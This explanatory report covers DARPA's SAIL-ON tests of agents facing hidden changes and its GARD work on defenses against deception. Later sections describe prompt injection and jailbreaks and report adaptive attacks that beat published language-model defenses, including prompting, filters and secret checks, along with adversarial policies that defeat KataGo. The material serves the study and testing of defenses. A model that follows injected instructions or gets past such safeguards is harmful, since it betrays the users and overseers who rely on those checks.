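### The missile that flew 51 km

"Novel" still needs a definition that a tester can apply. In symbols, the threshold test from Boult and colleagues, whose work DARPA helped to fund, counts a state of the world v as novel if

the smallest D(w, v) for any w in E is greater than δ

Here E is the agent's experience so far, D is the difference between two states for the task, and δ is the threshold. They judge whether a novelty matters by regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action it could have taken.

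If D is the difference in range and the longest flight in the agent's experience was exactly 50 km, the 51 km missile from Chadwick and colleagues differs by 1 km from the closest flight the agent has met. The missile is novel if δ is 0.5 km, but not if δ is 2 km.

Whether the extra kilometer of range is only a nuisance novelty, as Chadwick and colleagues suggest, depends on the route. If the jet passes 55 km from the launcher, neither missile can reach it, so the regret is zero. If it passes at 50.5 km, the new missile can shoot it down, and the regret is one aircraft. A planner that minimizes fuel use will route the jet as close to the 50 km line as it can, so the extra kilometer is most likely to matter in the best-optimized plans.

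Setting δ is hard for the same reason. If it is too low, the agent treats noise as novelty. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes what can happen to an underwater robot whose developers tested it only in a simulator, where any change in a sensor reading meant something had really changed. In the open sea the readings vary constantly, so the robot can keep reporting discrepancies and replanning until it freezes, drifts off course and loses contact with its operators. The remedy was to treat readings within certain bounds as equivalent.

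If δ is too high, an opponent can make a large change in steps too small to count as novel. Suppose δ is 2 km and the enemy extends its missiles' range by 1 km at a time. When the 52 km missile appears, the agent has already met one that flew 51 km, so the difference is only 1 km. The enemy can reach 60 km this way without any missile counting as novel. The theory allows measures that would detect this drift by comparing the whole pattern of recent ranges with the earlier pattern, but someone has to think of using one.

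Boult and colleagues call a novelty a "nuisance" when regret calculated from the true state of the world disagrees with regret calculated only from what the sensors could show. A perfect decoy fits this definition. Suppose an agent that has never met a decoy detects a fake launcher that no sensor can distinguish from a real one, and makes a long detour. The detour was correct given the sensor data, so the regret by that measure is zero. But the direct route was in fact safe, so the regret measured against the true state is the wasted fuel and time. Boult and colleagues advise test designers to avoid such cases or at least allow for them in the scoring. This makes the test fair, because no agent could have known better from the data, but a tester who simply avoids these cases leaves out the enemy's best deceptions.

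The theory is more useful to testers than to a system in the field, because judging whether the world is novel generally requires access to the ground truth, and calculating regret requires knowing the outcome. An agent can only estimate both.

### Can anyone generate novelty?

SAIL-ON needed software that could produce novel situations for its tests. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory built on generating novelty must be incomplete, because even a long list of worlds and possible changes to them is a closed world. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, instead define the kinds of change directly. They separate changes in how the world works from changes in how scenarios are produced. In chess, a rook that moves like a bishop would be the first kind, and a rook that starts on the bishop's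 square would presumably be the second. They also provide formal tests for eight categories of change.

The two positions can be reconciled because a list of changes, though known to the person who wrote it, can still surprise an agent that has never seen it. DARPA relied on this when it gave separate teams the job of creating novelty for tests, having complained that researchers usually invented it for their own systems. The teams' most important challenge was to produce novelty that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict. DARPA preferred software that generates situations unpredictably to software that picks from a large prepared set.

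A change can be unpredictable without being hostile. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model just produces another distribution of inputs. The same is true of a novelty generator whose output doesn't depend on the agent it is testing. Suppose it produces 20 changes and the agent adapts to 19. The agent scores 95 percent, but an enemy who finds the twentieth change can use it every time, so the average is misleading about novelties, as it was about conditions.

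DARPA asked the generator teams to expose the hidden assumptions of existing AI solutions in their domains, which is part of what an enemy would do. But it did not ask them to study each new agent and look for the change that would hurt it most. The teams had to cover the different types of novelty, and each agent had to face several domains. This was a good way to test whether an agent could adapt in general, but it gave a poor estimate of how the agent would do against someone who had studied it.

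Singh and colleagues imitated an enemy's method more closely. Their software examined successful solutions by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, listed the assumptions behind them, and broke one assumption at a time. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent, and the average for seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent. When the researchers told the models exactly what had changed, the models recovered about 72 percent of the loss on average. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding out what had changed rather than in dealing with it.

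The models GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80 percent of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 percent and Grok-4.20 in 55.3 percent. Weaker models tended to repeat the approach that had just failed, as the Navy's simulated planner did when it kept sending aircraft. The results support DARPA's decision to separate noticing a change from understanding it.

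Even this test was easier than what an enemy would present. Singh and colleagues wanted to be sure that every altered task had a solution, so they discarded any that GPT-5.5 never solved, whereas an enemy would use only those.

### What the framing does with the enemy

The announcement deliberately grouped adversaries with weather and terrain. DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, the program's web page, repeats the sentence, and the definition of novelty doesn't mention why a situation arose. The definition does cover other agents, and the program's later list of novelty types included opponents with new strategies or goals. But a new strategy counted as one more kind of change, like a larger game board. The framing doesn't separately address an opponent who picks a change because it will hurt this particular system, or who watches how the system adapts and then picks another.

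DARPA's definition of novelty leaves out whether someone might be staging the evidence, and this omission matters most when an agent adapts. DARPA wanted agents to learn from a handful of examples, such as a few hands of poker after sevens suddenly became wild. Nobody stages those hands to mislead the agent about the rules, but an enemy can stage a handful of examples. If a planner routes aircraft farther from every launcher after two missiles fly 60 km, the enemy can fire its only two long-range missiles on the first day and push every later mission onto a longer route. A planner that waits for 20 such missile flights is harder to mislead, but it may lose many aircraft while it waits if the enemy has many of these missiles. The right speed of learning therefore depends on whether the evidence might be staged.

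Another objection is that novelty depends on the agent's model, which makes systems hard to compare. A missile with a 60 km range is novel to a planner that assumes a maximum of 50 km, but not to one that assumes 100 km. The second planner never has to adapt, but its routes are longer on every mission. A contractor could reduce the novelty that its system meets by having it assume less. DARPA's definition can also give a different result from the one by Boult and colleagues. If a planner has met several 60 km missiles but its engineers never changed the 50 km limit, the next one is novel under DARPA's definition because it violates an assumption, but not under the other because the planner has met such missiles before.

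Because novelty depends on a system's model, two systems may find different things novel, so a contract can't usefully require a system to "handle novelty". It can limit the number of aircraft lost after a specified change, whatever each planner assumed beforehand. Still, this dependence on the model makes the definition fit war, where old technology can surprise an enemy who didn't plan for it, as pressure plates did when they defeated the jammers in Iraq.

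The best reply to the complaint about intent is that a system has to cope with a surprise whatever its cause, as with the jet's false sensor data. A vehicle whose camera suddenly shows nothing should probably slow down, switch to another sensor and alert its operator before anyone knows whether dust or a smoke grenade blocked the view. A system that had to establish hostile intent first would react too late to an attack, and it would have no response to a real dust storm.

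The broad framing also suited SAIL-ON as a basic research program. DARPA expected the teams to publish freely and to test their agents on tasks such as board games, video games and image recognition. A program about particular enemy tricks would have become outdated quickly, and some of the tricks would have been secret. This is an inference from how DARPA set up the program, not a reason DARPA gave.

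The reply covers only the system's first response, because an opponent, unlike dust, can attack the second sensor next. Novelty therefore describes the system's immediate problem better than noise, but not the contest that follows. DARPA left deliberate deception to GARD, and a systematic search for weaknesses in battlefield AI came only with a later program, SABER. DARPA (2025) proposed a specialist red team for SABER and still described the operational security risks of such systems as "unknown".

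## 2019 to 2023: what happened when agents were tested on hidden changes

SAIL-ON ran until 2023. DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to test them, with what Holder and colleagues call a firewall between the two groups. The builders knew, for example, that their agents would play Monopoly, but not which rule would change or when. In the Monopoly tests, the testers also didn't know how the agents worked.

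Most of the tasks were games. Agents played Monopoly, Angry Birds and the shooting game Doom, gathered materials to build a pogo stick in a version of Minecraft, and balanced a pole on a moving cart. Other tasks involved recognizing images or activities. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes GNOME, the simulator that let testers slip new objects or altered properties into Monopoly and measure how an agent reacted. By the end, each agent had to cope with eight types of change in three domains and in a separate military simulation, which made it harder for builders to rely on fixes specific to one game.

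### Eight types of change

A working group drew up the eight types, and DARPA phased them in, starting with objects. Doctor and colleagues report that teams also made easy, medium and hard versions. The military examples below come from the Navy researchers.

| Type | What changes | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals of their own | An embassy that the jet must not hit stands near the target |
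| Agents | Things with goals | A launcher's missiles fly farther |
| Actions | How another agent can behave | A launcher starts to move, or turns out to be a decoy |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | The launcher now sits in more difficult terrain |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Aircraft can only communicate over a shorter distance |
| Environment | Conditions that don't depend on any one thing | Bad weather slows aircraft down |
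| Goals | What another agent is trying to do | Launchers stop guarding the depot and hunt the jet |
| Events | Developments that no agent directly causes | An enemy fighter appears in the middle of the mission |

Some changes can fit more than one type. Chadwick and colleagues classified a target that becomes harder to destroy under interactions, while a later paper by some of the same researchers classified it under relations. Like DARPA's definition of novelty, the list also doesn't distinguish changes by their cause, so a launcher that drives away and one that turns out to be a dummy both count as changes in an enemy's actions.

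### How the scores work

A trial begins with normal games. At some point the testers introduce a change without announcing it, and the change lasts until the trial ends. They run many trials, introducing the change at different points. For comparison, they also test a baseline agent that plays well but has no special means of handling change.

A trial counts as a correct detection only if the agent reports a change after it happens and raises no false alarm beforehand. An agent that misses the change in one of ten trials and raises a false alarm in two others scores 0.7. The testers also count how many games the agent took to notice the change.

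Two formulas measure how well the agent copes:

reaction performance = (agent's result after the change) / (baseline's result before it)

relative improvement = (agent's result after the change) / (agent's result after it + baseline's result after it)

Suppose the baseline wins 80 percent of its games before the change and 30 percent after it, while the new agent wins 60 percent after it. Reaction performance is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, so the agent does three quarters as well in the changed game as the baseline did in the original. Relative improvement is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67. A score of 0.5 would mean the two did equally well after the change.

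Both measures can overstate how well an agent handles a hidden change. If the baseline wins no games after the change, a single win gives the new agent a relative improvement of 1.0, the highest possible score. An agent that wins 60 percent of its games both before and after the change gets a reaction performance of 0.75, even if it never detected the change.

The program also scored the first tenth of the games after the change separately. If 50 games follow the change and the agent wins one of the first five, its initial reaction performance is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. A slow start matters much more in war than in Monopoly, where a player can keep playing after a loss, because an air force that loses aircraft in four of its first five missions may be unable to fly the other 45.

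### Scenario Zero

In the Navy researchers' Scenario Zero, an AI-flown jet attacks an ammunition depot guarded by two missile launchers. The researchers ran it as a campaign, a series of simulated battles over the same ground. Details such as starting positions can vary between battles, so the agent has to distinguish a real change from normal variation. The baseline agent succeeded while the missiles' range stayed fixed, but when the range increased, it didn't detect the change and kept losing aircraft.

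An agent scored 1 for destroying the depot in time without losses, 0.5 for turning back safely, and 0 for losing aircraft or running out of time. Chadwick and colleagues treated a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent had detected the change and understood it well enough to abort. But an agent that turned back safely from every mission would also average 0.5, so the score measures whether the agent avoided disaster and is weak evidence of what it noticed.

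Chadwick and colleagues also proposed turning one of the launchers into a decoy, but reported no results. Scenario Zero probably could not have measured the effect. The jet already avoids both launchers, so if one were fake, the jet would still fly around both, destroy the depot and score 1. The decoy would have fooled the agent completely, but only made its route longer than necessary, which doesn't affect the score unless time runs out. A useful decoy test would need to penalize the agent for being fooled, for example by giving it a limited supply of missiles that it could waste on a dummy.

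### The same problem in a more realistic simulator

In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2024), Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested HYDRA, an agent built to handle change, on a similar mission, in which two F-35s had to destroy a radar station guarded by one launcher. HYDRA came from earlier work on games. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes versions for Angry Birds, the pole on a cart and the pogo stick.

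HYDRA plans with a written model of the world, which includes the missiles' range. After each battle, it compares the outcome with the model's prediction and adds up the differences into an inconsistency score. Each lost aircraft adds 10 points. If the score passes a threshold, HYDRA tries small changes to the model, such as making the missiles' range one grid square longer, and keeps the one that best explains what happened. In one test the score was 20, and HYDRA took 74 seconds to extend the range by one square and plan a route farther from the launcher.

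The baseline was the same agent with this repair process switched off. In the high-fidelity simulator, the results after the change were as follows.

| Change | Target destroyed, baseline | Target destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft survived, baseline | Aircraft survived, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Target harder to destroy | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% |

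Another test placed a protected site near the target. The agent learned from a news report after the battle that it had hit the site, and from then on the right decision was to call off the attack. The baseline destroyed the site every time, and HYDRA destroyed it 5 percent of the time.

HYDRA did worst on the change that Scenario Zero was built around. It detected the longer range every time and saved most of its aircraft, but it rarely destroyed the target. Measured by targets destroyed, its reaction performance was 0.09 and its relative improvement was 1.0. Anyone who saw only the second figure would think the problem was solved.

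The percentages seem to come from a single 20-battle campaign for each change. For missile range, they match nine battles before the change and 11 after it, which would make the 9 percent one destroyed target. So few battles can show only that HYDRA beat an agent that failed completely. HYDRA also did worse than the baseline in ordinary battles. Before the missile range changed, it raised false alarms 22 percent of the time and destroyed 78 percent of its targets, while the baseline destroyed all of them. Chao and colleagues explain that HYDRA's model did not yet cover all of the simulator's normal randomness, so HYDRA was partly mistaking noise for novelty.

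In a simpler simulator with less randomness, HYDRA raised no false alarms and destroyed the target every time after the missile range grew, but aircraft survived only 50 percent of the time. The same agent facing the same kind of change left nearly opposite impressions in the two simulators, which is a good reason to be careful with results from games.

HYDRA also sometimes succeeded with a wrong explanation. When advanced enemy fighters appeared, it often inferred that the launcher's missiles had a longer range, so it flew a wider route that happened to avoid the fighters.

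### Monopoly with new rules

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method in Monopoly. Suppose a player has $500 and pays the $50 fine to get out of jail. The agent expects the player to have $450 left but sees $477. It tries every fine from $1 to $500, finds that only $23 explains the balance, and plans with the new fine from then on.

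The outside testers ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each, with more than 60 different changes. The agent raised no false alarms and detected every change except in the hardest group of changes to relations, where it found 80 percent. Some changes in that group only show up in particular situations, such as when a player owns all the green properties, which are expensive, and the agent might never reach those situations.

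After the changes, the agent's reaction performance was between 1.13 and 1.52. The baseline had won 65 percent of its games, so the agent won roughly 74 to 99 percent. The agent had already scored between 1.22 and 1.50 before anything changed, so its high scores afterward came from being much better at Monopoly than the baseline rather than from adapting to the changes.

A separate experiment by Thai and colleagues is more informative. After a change, the agent won 68 to 76 percent of its games with its novelty handling switched off, depending on the type of change, and 82 to 90 percent with it on. Noticing and adapting added 7 to 17 percentage points. If the opponents were comparable, the agent without novelty handling would still have had a reaction performance above 1.

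Coltrane, an agent from Charles River Analytics, considers several explanations for a change at once. If the price of Boardwalk doubles in Monopoly, the rents may have doubled too, or all the prices in that color group, or only that one price. In *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues explain that Coltrane adjusts its confidence in each explanation while it keeps playing, and report that it typically recovered within a fraction of a game. Their later and fuller account, *Coltrane* (2025), says that outside testing and their own demonstrations showed performance returning to its earlier level or better.

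Some changes take longer to notice than others, however good the agent is. An agent can detect an altered die the first time it shows an 8. But if a die is loaded to show a 1 or a 2 half the time rather than a third of the time, the agent needs more evidence. After about 72 rolls, the expected number of 1s and 2s is three standard deviations above normal, so the agent can be fairly confident that the difference isn't chance. Four players throwing two dice each produce 72 rolls in nine rounds, which is quick enough in Monopoly but would be far too slow if each roll were a missile fired at an aircraft.

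### People against programs in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) provides the best comparison with humans. It combines one change of each of the eight types with each of five physical tasks, such as rolling or dropping an object onto a target. The human players were 47 volunteers, none of them experienced at Angry Birds.

People correctly detected the change in 96 percent of trials, usually in the first altered level. Datalab, the best of the programs that had to notice changes themselves, correctly detected it in about 45 percent and took around eight levels. The learning programs were told when the change happened, so the test measured only how well they adapted. The table shows how often people and one of the two best learning programs passed the altered levels after some practice.

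| What changed | People | Adaptive program | Same program without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color of a pig or block | 95% | 79% | 65% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% | 6% |
| An updraft gets stronger | 78% | 56% | 7% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% | 10% |
| The slingshot moves to the right-hand side | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity turns upside down | 92% | 1% | 0% |
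| The updraft becomes a downdraft | 78% | 45% | 7% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 21% | 27% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 15% |

The comparison favors the program, which had 40 altered levels in each trial and was scored on the last 20, while people had four and were scored on the last two. But people also had a lifetime of experience with wind and magnets.

Adaptation nearly tripled the average score. The two near-zero scores came from the trajectory calculator that Gamage and colleagues supplied for aiming, which assumes a slingshot on the left and normal gravity. The program could learn new targets and new timing, but it couldn't alter the calculator. Any system that combines learning parts with fixed parts can fail in this way, and most military systems will have many fixed parts.

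### Why noticing a change mattered less than expected

DARPA had asked for agents that detect, characterize and accommodate change, in that order. Holder and colleagues concluded that how well agents reacted to changes did not directly depend on how accurately they detected them, and that working out what had changed did not significantly help agents adapt. Some agents did well because their approach never relied on the detail that changed.

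One of the four, Ted Senator, managed the program, so this isn't an attempt to make DARPA's original plan look good. They give no figures to support the lesson, but the published experiments mostly fit it. Thai and colleagues' agent kept winning with its novelty handling turned off, and HYDRA escaped enemy fighters that it had mistaken for longer-range missiles.

Some evidence, however, suggests that knowing about a change helps performance. In Angry Birds, Gamage and colleagues found only one combination of change and task in which people did equally well whether or not they noticed the change. In a few others, people who took longer to notice tended to do worse. When researchers in 2026 told language models exactly what had changed in their computer tasks, the models recovered most of their lost performance.

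These findings are compatible if the value of an explanation depends on how specific it is. A pilot can plan a route after learning that the missiles now reach 60 km, but not after learning only that "an event has occurred." In SAIL-ON's last phase, agents had to describe changes using the eight types, which are closer to the vaguer statement. A rough explanation can still be enough when several causes call for the same response, such as staying farther away, but not when they call for different ones. Enemy fighters, unlike a launcher, can follow a jet onto its wider route, so they may require a different response.

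Designers of military systems should first make them resilient, with generous safety margins, and rely on detection for changes that exceed those margins.

Holder and colleagues also found that an agent's ability to act matters. A game player can try something and see what happens, but image-recognition software needs someone to supply the right answers. A person detector has the same limitation. If it misses a soldier who crawls past, nothing in its data will reveal the mistake, and it will miss the next one too.

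Their other two lessons concern the tests. Hiding the changes was essential, but it makes the results hard for outside reviewers to check. No one has found a clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change will be, because that depends heavily on the agent. So if one system handled 90 percent of hidden changes and another handled 70 percent, a buyer can't tell which is better unless both faced the same changes.

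### Hidden changes and chosen changes

The firewall kept the builders from preparing for the hidden changes, but in the Monopoly tests it also kept the testers from studying the agent for weak points, as an enemy would. The Angry Birds results suggest how much this matters. The adaptive program's average of 44 percent would fall to zero if an opponent moved the slingshot every time. People would still pass 69 percent under the change that was worst for them.

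The testers also left each change in place. In the simpler simulator, HYDRA typically needed one battle to learn a change in weather, enemy patrols or the aircraft it faced. If such a change came once in 20 battles, HYDRA would be wrong about the conditions in 5 percent of them. An enemy who changed something every second battle could make it wrong in half of them, even if it learned perfectly from each battle.

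Deception causes a more basic problem, because HYDRA and the Monopoly agents noticed changes when their predictions failed, and a successful decoy makes the predictions come true. The agent predicts a launcher, its sensors show one, and it flies around the decoy without incident. The enemy can also mislead an agent by making a prediction fail on purpose, since HYDRA could revise a missile's range after a single battle.

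The opponents in these tests did little to surprise or deceive the agents. Thai and colleagues' title refers to adversarial environments, but their agent didn't model its opponents' strategies. They name predicting other agents' behavior as the biggest area for growth. The Navy researchers included moving launchers and decoys among their changes to enemy actions, but Chao and colleagues left that whole category out of their experiment.

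SAIL-ON's published agents were mostly planners and game-learning programs. Holder and colleagues mention language models only as a promising direction for later research. Singh and colleagues tested language models on altered tasks in 2026, but their tests had no opponent who watched the models adapt and then changed the task again.

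## 2019 to 2026: defenses against deliberate deception and the attackers who adapt to them

SAIL-ON's testers hid their changes from the agents, but they did not pick each change to beat a particular agent. DARPA studied attackers who do that in a separate four-year program, whose call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), came out a month before SAIL-ON's. DARPA excluded research on robustness to noise in general from GARD because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that most noise models would treat as too unlikely to matter, an argument that SAIL-ON's call left out.

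### What DARPA wanted from GARD

DARPA described an arms race that defenders were losing. Attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target, and researchers had begun to suspect that defending was harder than attacking. Most defenses worked only against the attack they were designed for, so a slightly different attack could get past them. DARPA therefore refused to fund work that dealt only with specific attacks. It wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests. Attackers in those tests might know everything about the model, be able only to send it inputs and see its answers, or have no access to it at all.

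The teams had to use published attacks and could not develop new ones for their own research. The testers would add attacks as other researchers published them. The restriction makes sense for an open program that doesn't want to give anyone new attacks, but an enemy would not publish a good attack.

DARPA set numerical goals using two ratios:

success rate = (M − P)/(N − P)

improvement = (M − P)/(B − P)

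N is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it. Under attack, its accuracy is P with no defense, B with a standard defense, and M with the new defense. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 percent, the standard defense brings it back to 30, and the new defense brings it back to 50. The new defense recovers 40 of the 80 points lost, so its success rate is 40/80 = 0.5. The standard defense recovers 20 points, so the improvement is 40/20 = 2.

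By the last phase, DARPA wanted a success rate above 0.95, which in this example means accuracy above 86 percent. It also wanted an improvement above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. The target of 100 is odd because a defense can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack took away. A team could therefore meet it only if the standard defense it compared itself with recovered less than 1 percent of the loss.

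### The tools and the handover

DARPA's *GARD*, the program's web page, lists the tools and data that came out of the program but no scores against these goals. The main items, which DARPA (2021) released to the public, were:

- Armory, a test bed that runs a defense against known attacks and lets testers vary the scenario
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defenses that existed before GARD and that the program expanded
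- APRICOT, a set of images for testing whether printed patches fool object detectors
- a self-study course from Google with defenses that were already known to be broken, so that researchers could practice finding the faults

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, explained in Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the toolbox was for developers and Armory was for the people who test what developers build or buy. Draper expected "a game of cat and mouse" and did not think any defense would stay perfect. The hope was that if everyone used the same toolbox, a new defense could reach them all soon after a new attack appeared. The specialists who emailed jammer settings to Iraq had worked in much the same way, but the settings arrived weeks late.

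Draper also said that practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, but nobody could yet say how much a defense adds to an AI model. This was a large gap for a program with "guaranteeing" in its name, and the program had about a year left.

In March 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said the agency had provided some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI use across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. Turek called the defenses state of the art but gave no figures. GARD's rules had excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems. The office therefore received a useful way of testing models, but no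 evidence that any particular military model was safe. Draper had told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, that a related program would deal more specifically with the military.

### Adversarial training and certified guarantees

The standard defense in GARD's comparisons was adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues had proposed. For each training image, the software first attacks its own model by repeating the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

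new image = clip(old image + α·sign(∇ₓL))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every pixel within the allowed distance ε of the original. The software then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered image correctly. With ten attack steps, each image takes about 11 slope calculations instead of one, so the method is slow.

DARPA liked the method because it doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the change. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts it among the few defenses that kept any advantage once researchers designed attacks to beat them, "despite its poor performance". It covers only changes within ε, a weakness Gilmer and colleagues showed with altered backgrounds.

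Adversarial training also doesn't prove that a model is robust, since someone may later find a better attack within ε. A certified guarantee is a proof that, for a given image, no change within a stated limit will alter the model's answer. For example, the simple detector that adds up weighted pixels had weights whose sizes added up to 100, so changing every pixel by at most ε can lower its score by at most 100ε. If a person scores 0.5 and the detector reports anything above zero, no change smaller than 0.005 per pixel can hide that person. The calculation is much harder for a real network and has to use conservative estimates, so the certified limit is usually smaller than what the network could withstand.

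The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so a model that labels a tank "bus" may be able to certify "bus". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that exploits this. They changed images by more than the certified limit, but in ways that people would hardly notice, and the model gave a wrong answer with a certificate attached. The certificate was still mathematically valid, because small changes to the altered image would not change the wrong answer.

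Both methods are useful if the limit is realistic, but a limit of half a percent change per pixel does not cover a tank hidden under a haystack.

### Thirteen defenses, then twelve more

The designer of a defense has to act before the attacker, who can then read about the defense, work out which part it depends on, and attack that part. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly every new paper on defenses included one, up from almost none in 2017.

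Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether designers were now testing their defenses effectively against adaptive attacks. They selected 13 defenses for image and audio classifiers and similar models from the field's leading conferences, covering a range of ideas, and got around all 13. Most gave no protection at all. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

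One of the 13 defenses made the network's output jump erratically after tiny changes to the input, so attackers could not calculate a useful slope. The weak points remained but were harder to find by the usual method. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several designers had combined their idea with adversarial training, and the result was weaker than adversarial training alone.

Five years later, attackers were targeting language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text, such as an email, that the model reads while working for somebody else. A language model that summarizes captured documents for a military staff would be exposed to prompt injection, since the enemy wrote the documents.

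*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in their original evaluations.

| Kind of defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defenses) | Marks or repeats trusted instructions, or adds protective ones | Over 95% against all three |
| Extra training (3) | Trains the model on known attacks | 96 to 100% |
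| Filters (4) | A separate model screens what goes in or comes out | 71% against one, over 90% against three |
| Secret checks (2) | Runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 95% against one, every case against the other |

Two of the prompting defenses had let through as few as 1 percent of attacks when tested against a fixed list of old attacks. Attackers succeeded against one of the secret checks 76 percent of the time when they knew nothing about it and 95 percent of the time when they knew exactly how it worked, which gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps.

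Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 people. On a sample of the same tasks, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded on every task, which was enough to count as a success for the whole group. The researchers also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, feedback from the defense. A hurried or ignorant attacker would do worse, and the researchers still consider filters useful against such people, but an army should assume that its main opponent is patient and well informed.

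### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

The image and language attacks mostly involved searching for an input that produced a chosen answer. Attacking a Go program is closer to inventing a tactic. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory, and can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. Programs have been far better than any human at Go for years.

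Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program that played only against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. This program could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but could not see the network's weights. KataGo did not learn from these games.

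The first attacker took 20 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13 percent of what KataGo had needed. It beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

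Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the patched version, and it learned to maneuver KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, by their estimate 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97 percent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to beat the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

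The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because it has learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, often until one move before it lost the ring. In SAIL-ON's terms, KataGo failed at the first step because it didn't detect that anything was wrong, even though the attacker had changed no rules and every stone was visible.

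Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player this weak should win none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90 percent of the time. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

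### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with these rings. Within months the old attacker was losing nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was the KataGo developer's own defense, after a year or more of extra training. The second was a nine-round arms race in which an attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to beat that attacker. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The team then trained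 new attackers against each defense.

| Defender | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
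| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Only the "gift" attack was a new idea, and the others were all variations on the ring. In the gift attack, KataGo pointlessly offers two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. After nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker in the series almost every time, yet a ring of a slightly different shape still fooled it. The variations look much alike to a human, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against any of them virtually every time.

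When the nine-round defender examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent. In the nine-round race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. The researchers think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if someone can find a way to produce them with less computing.

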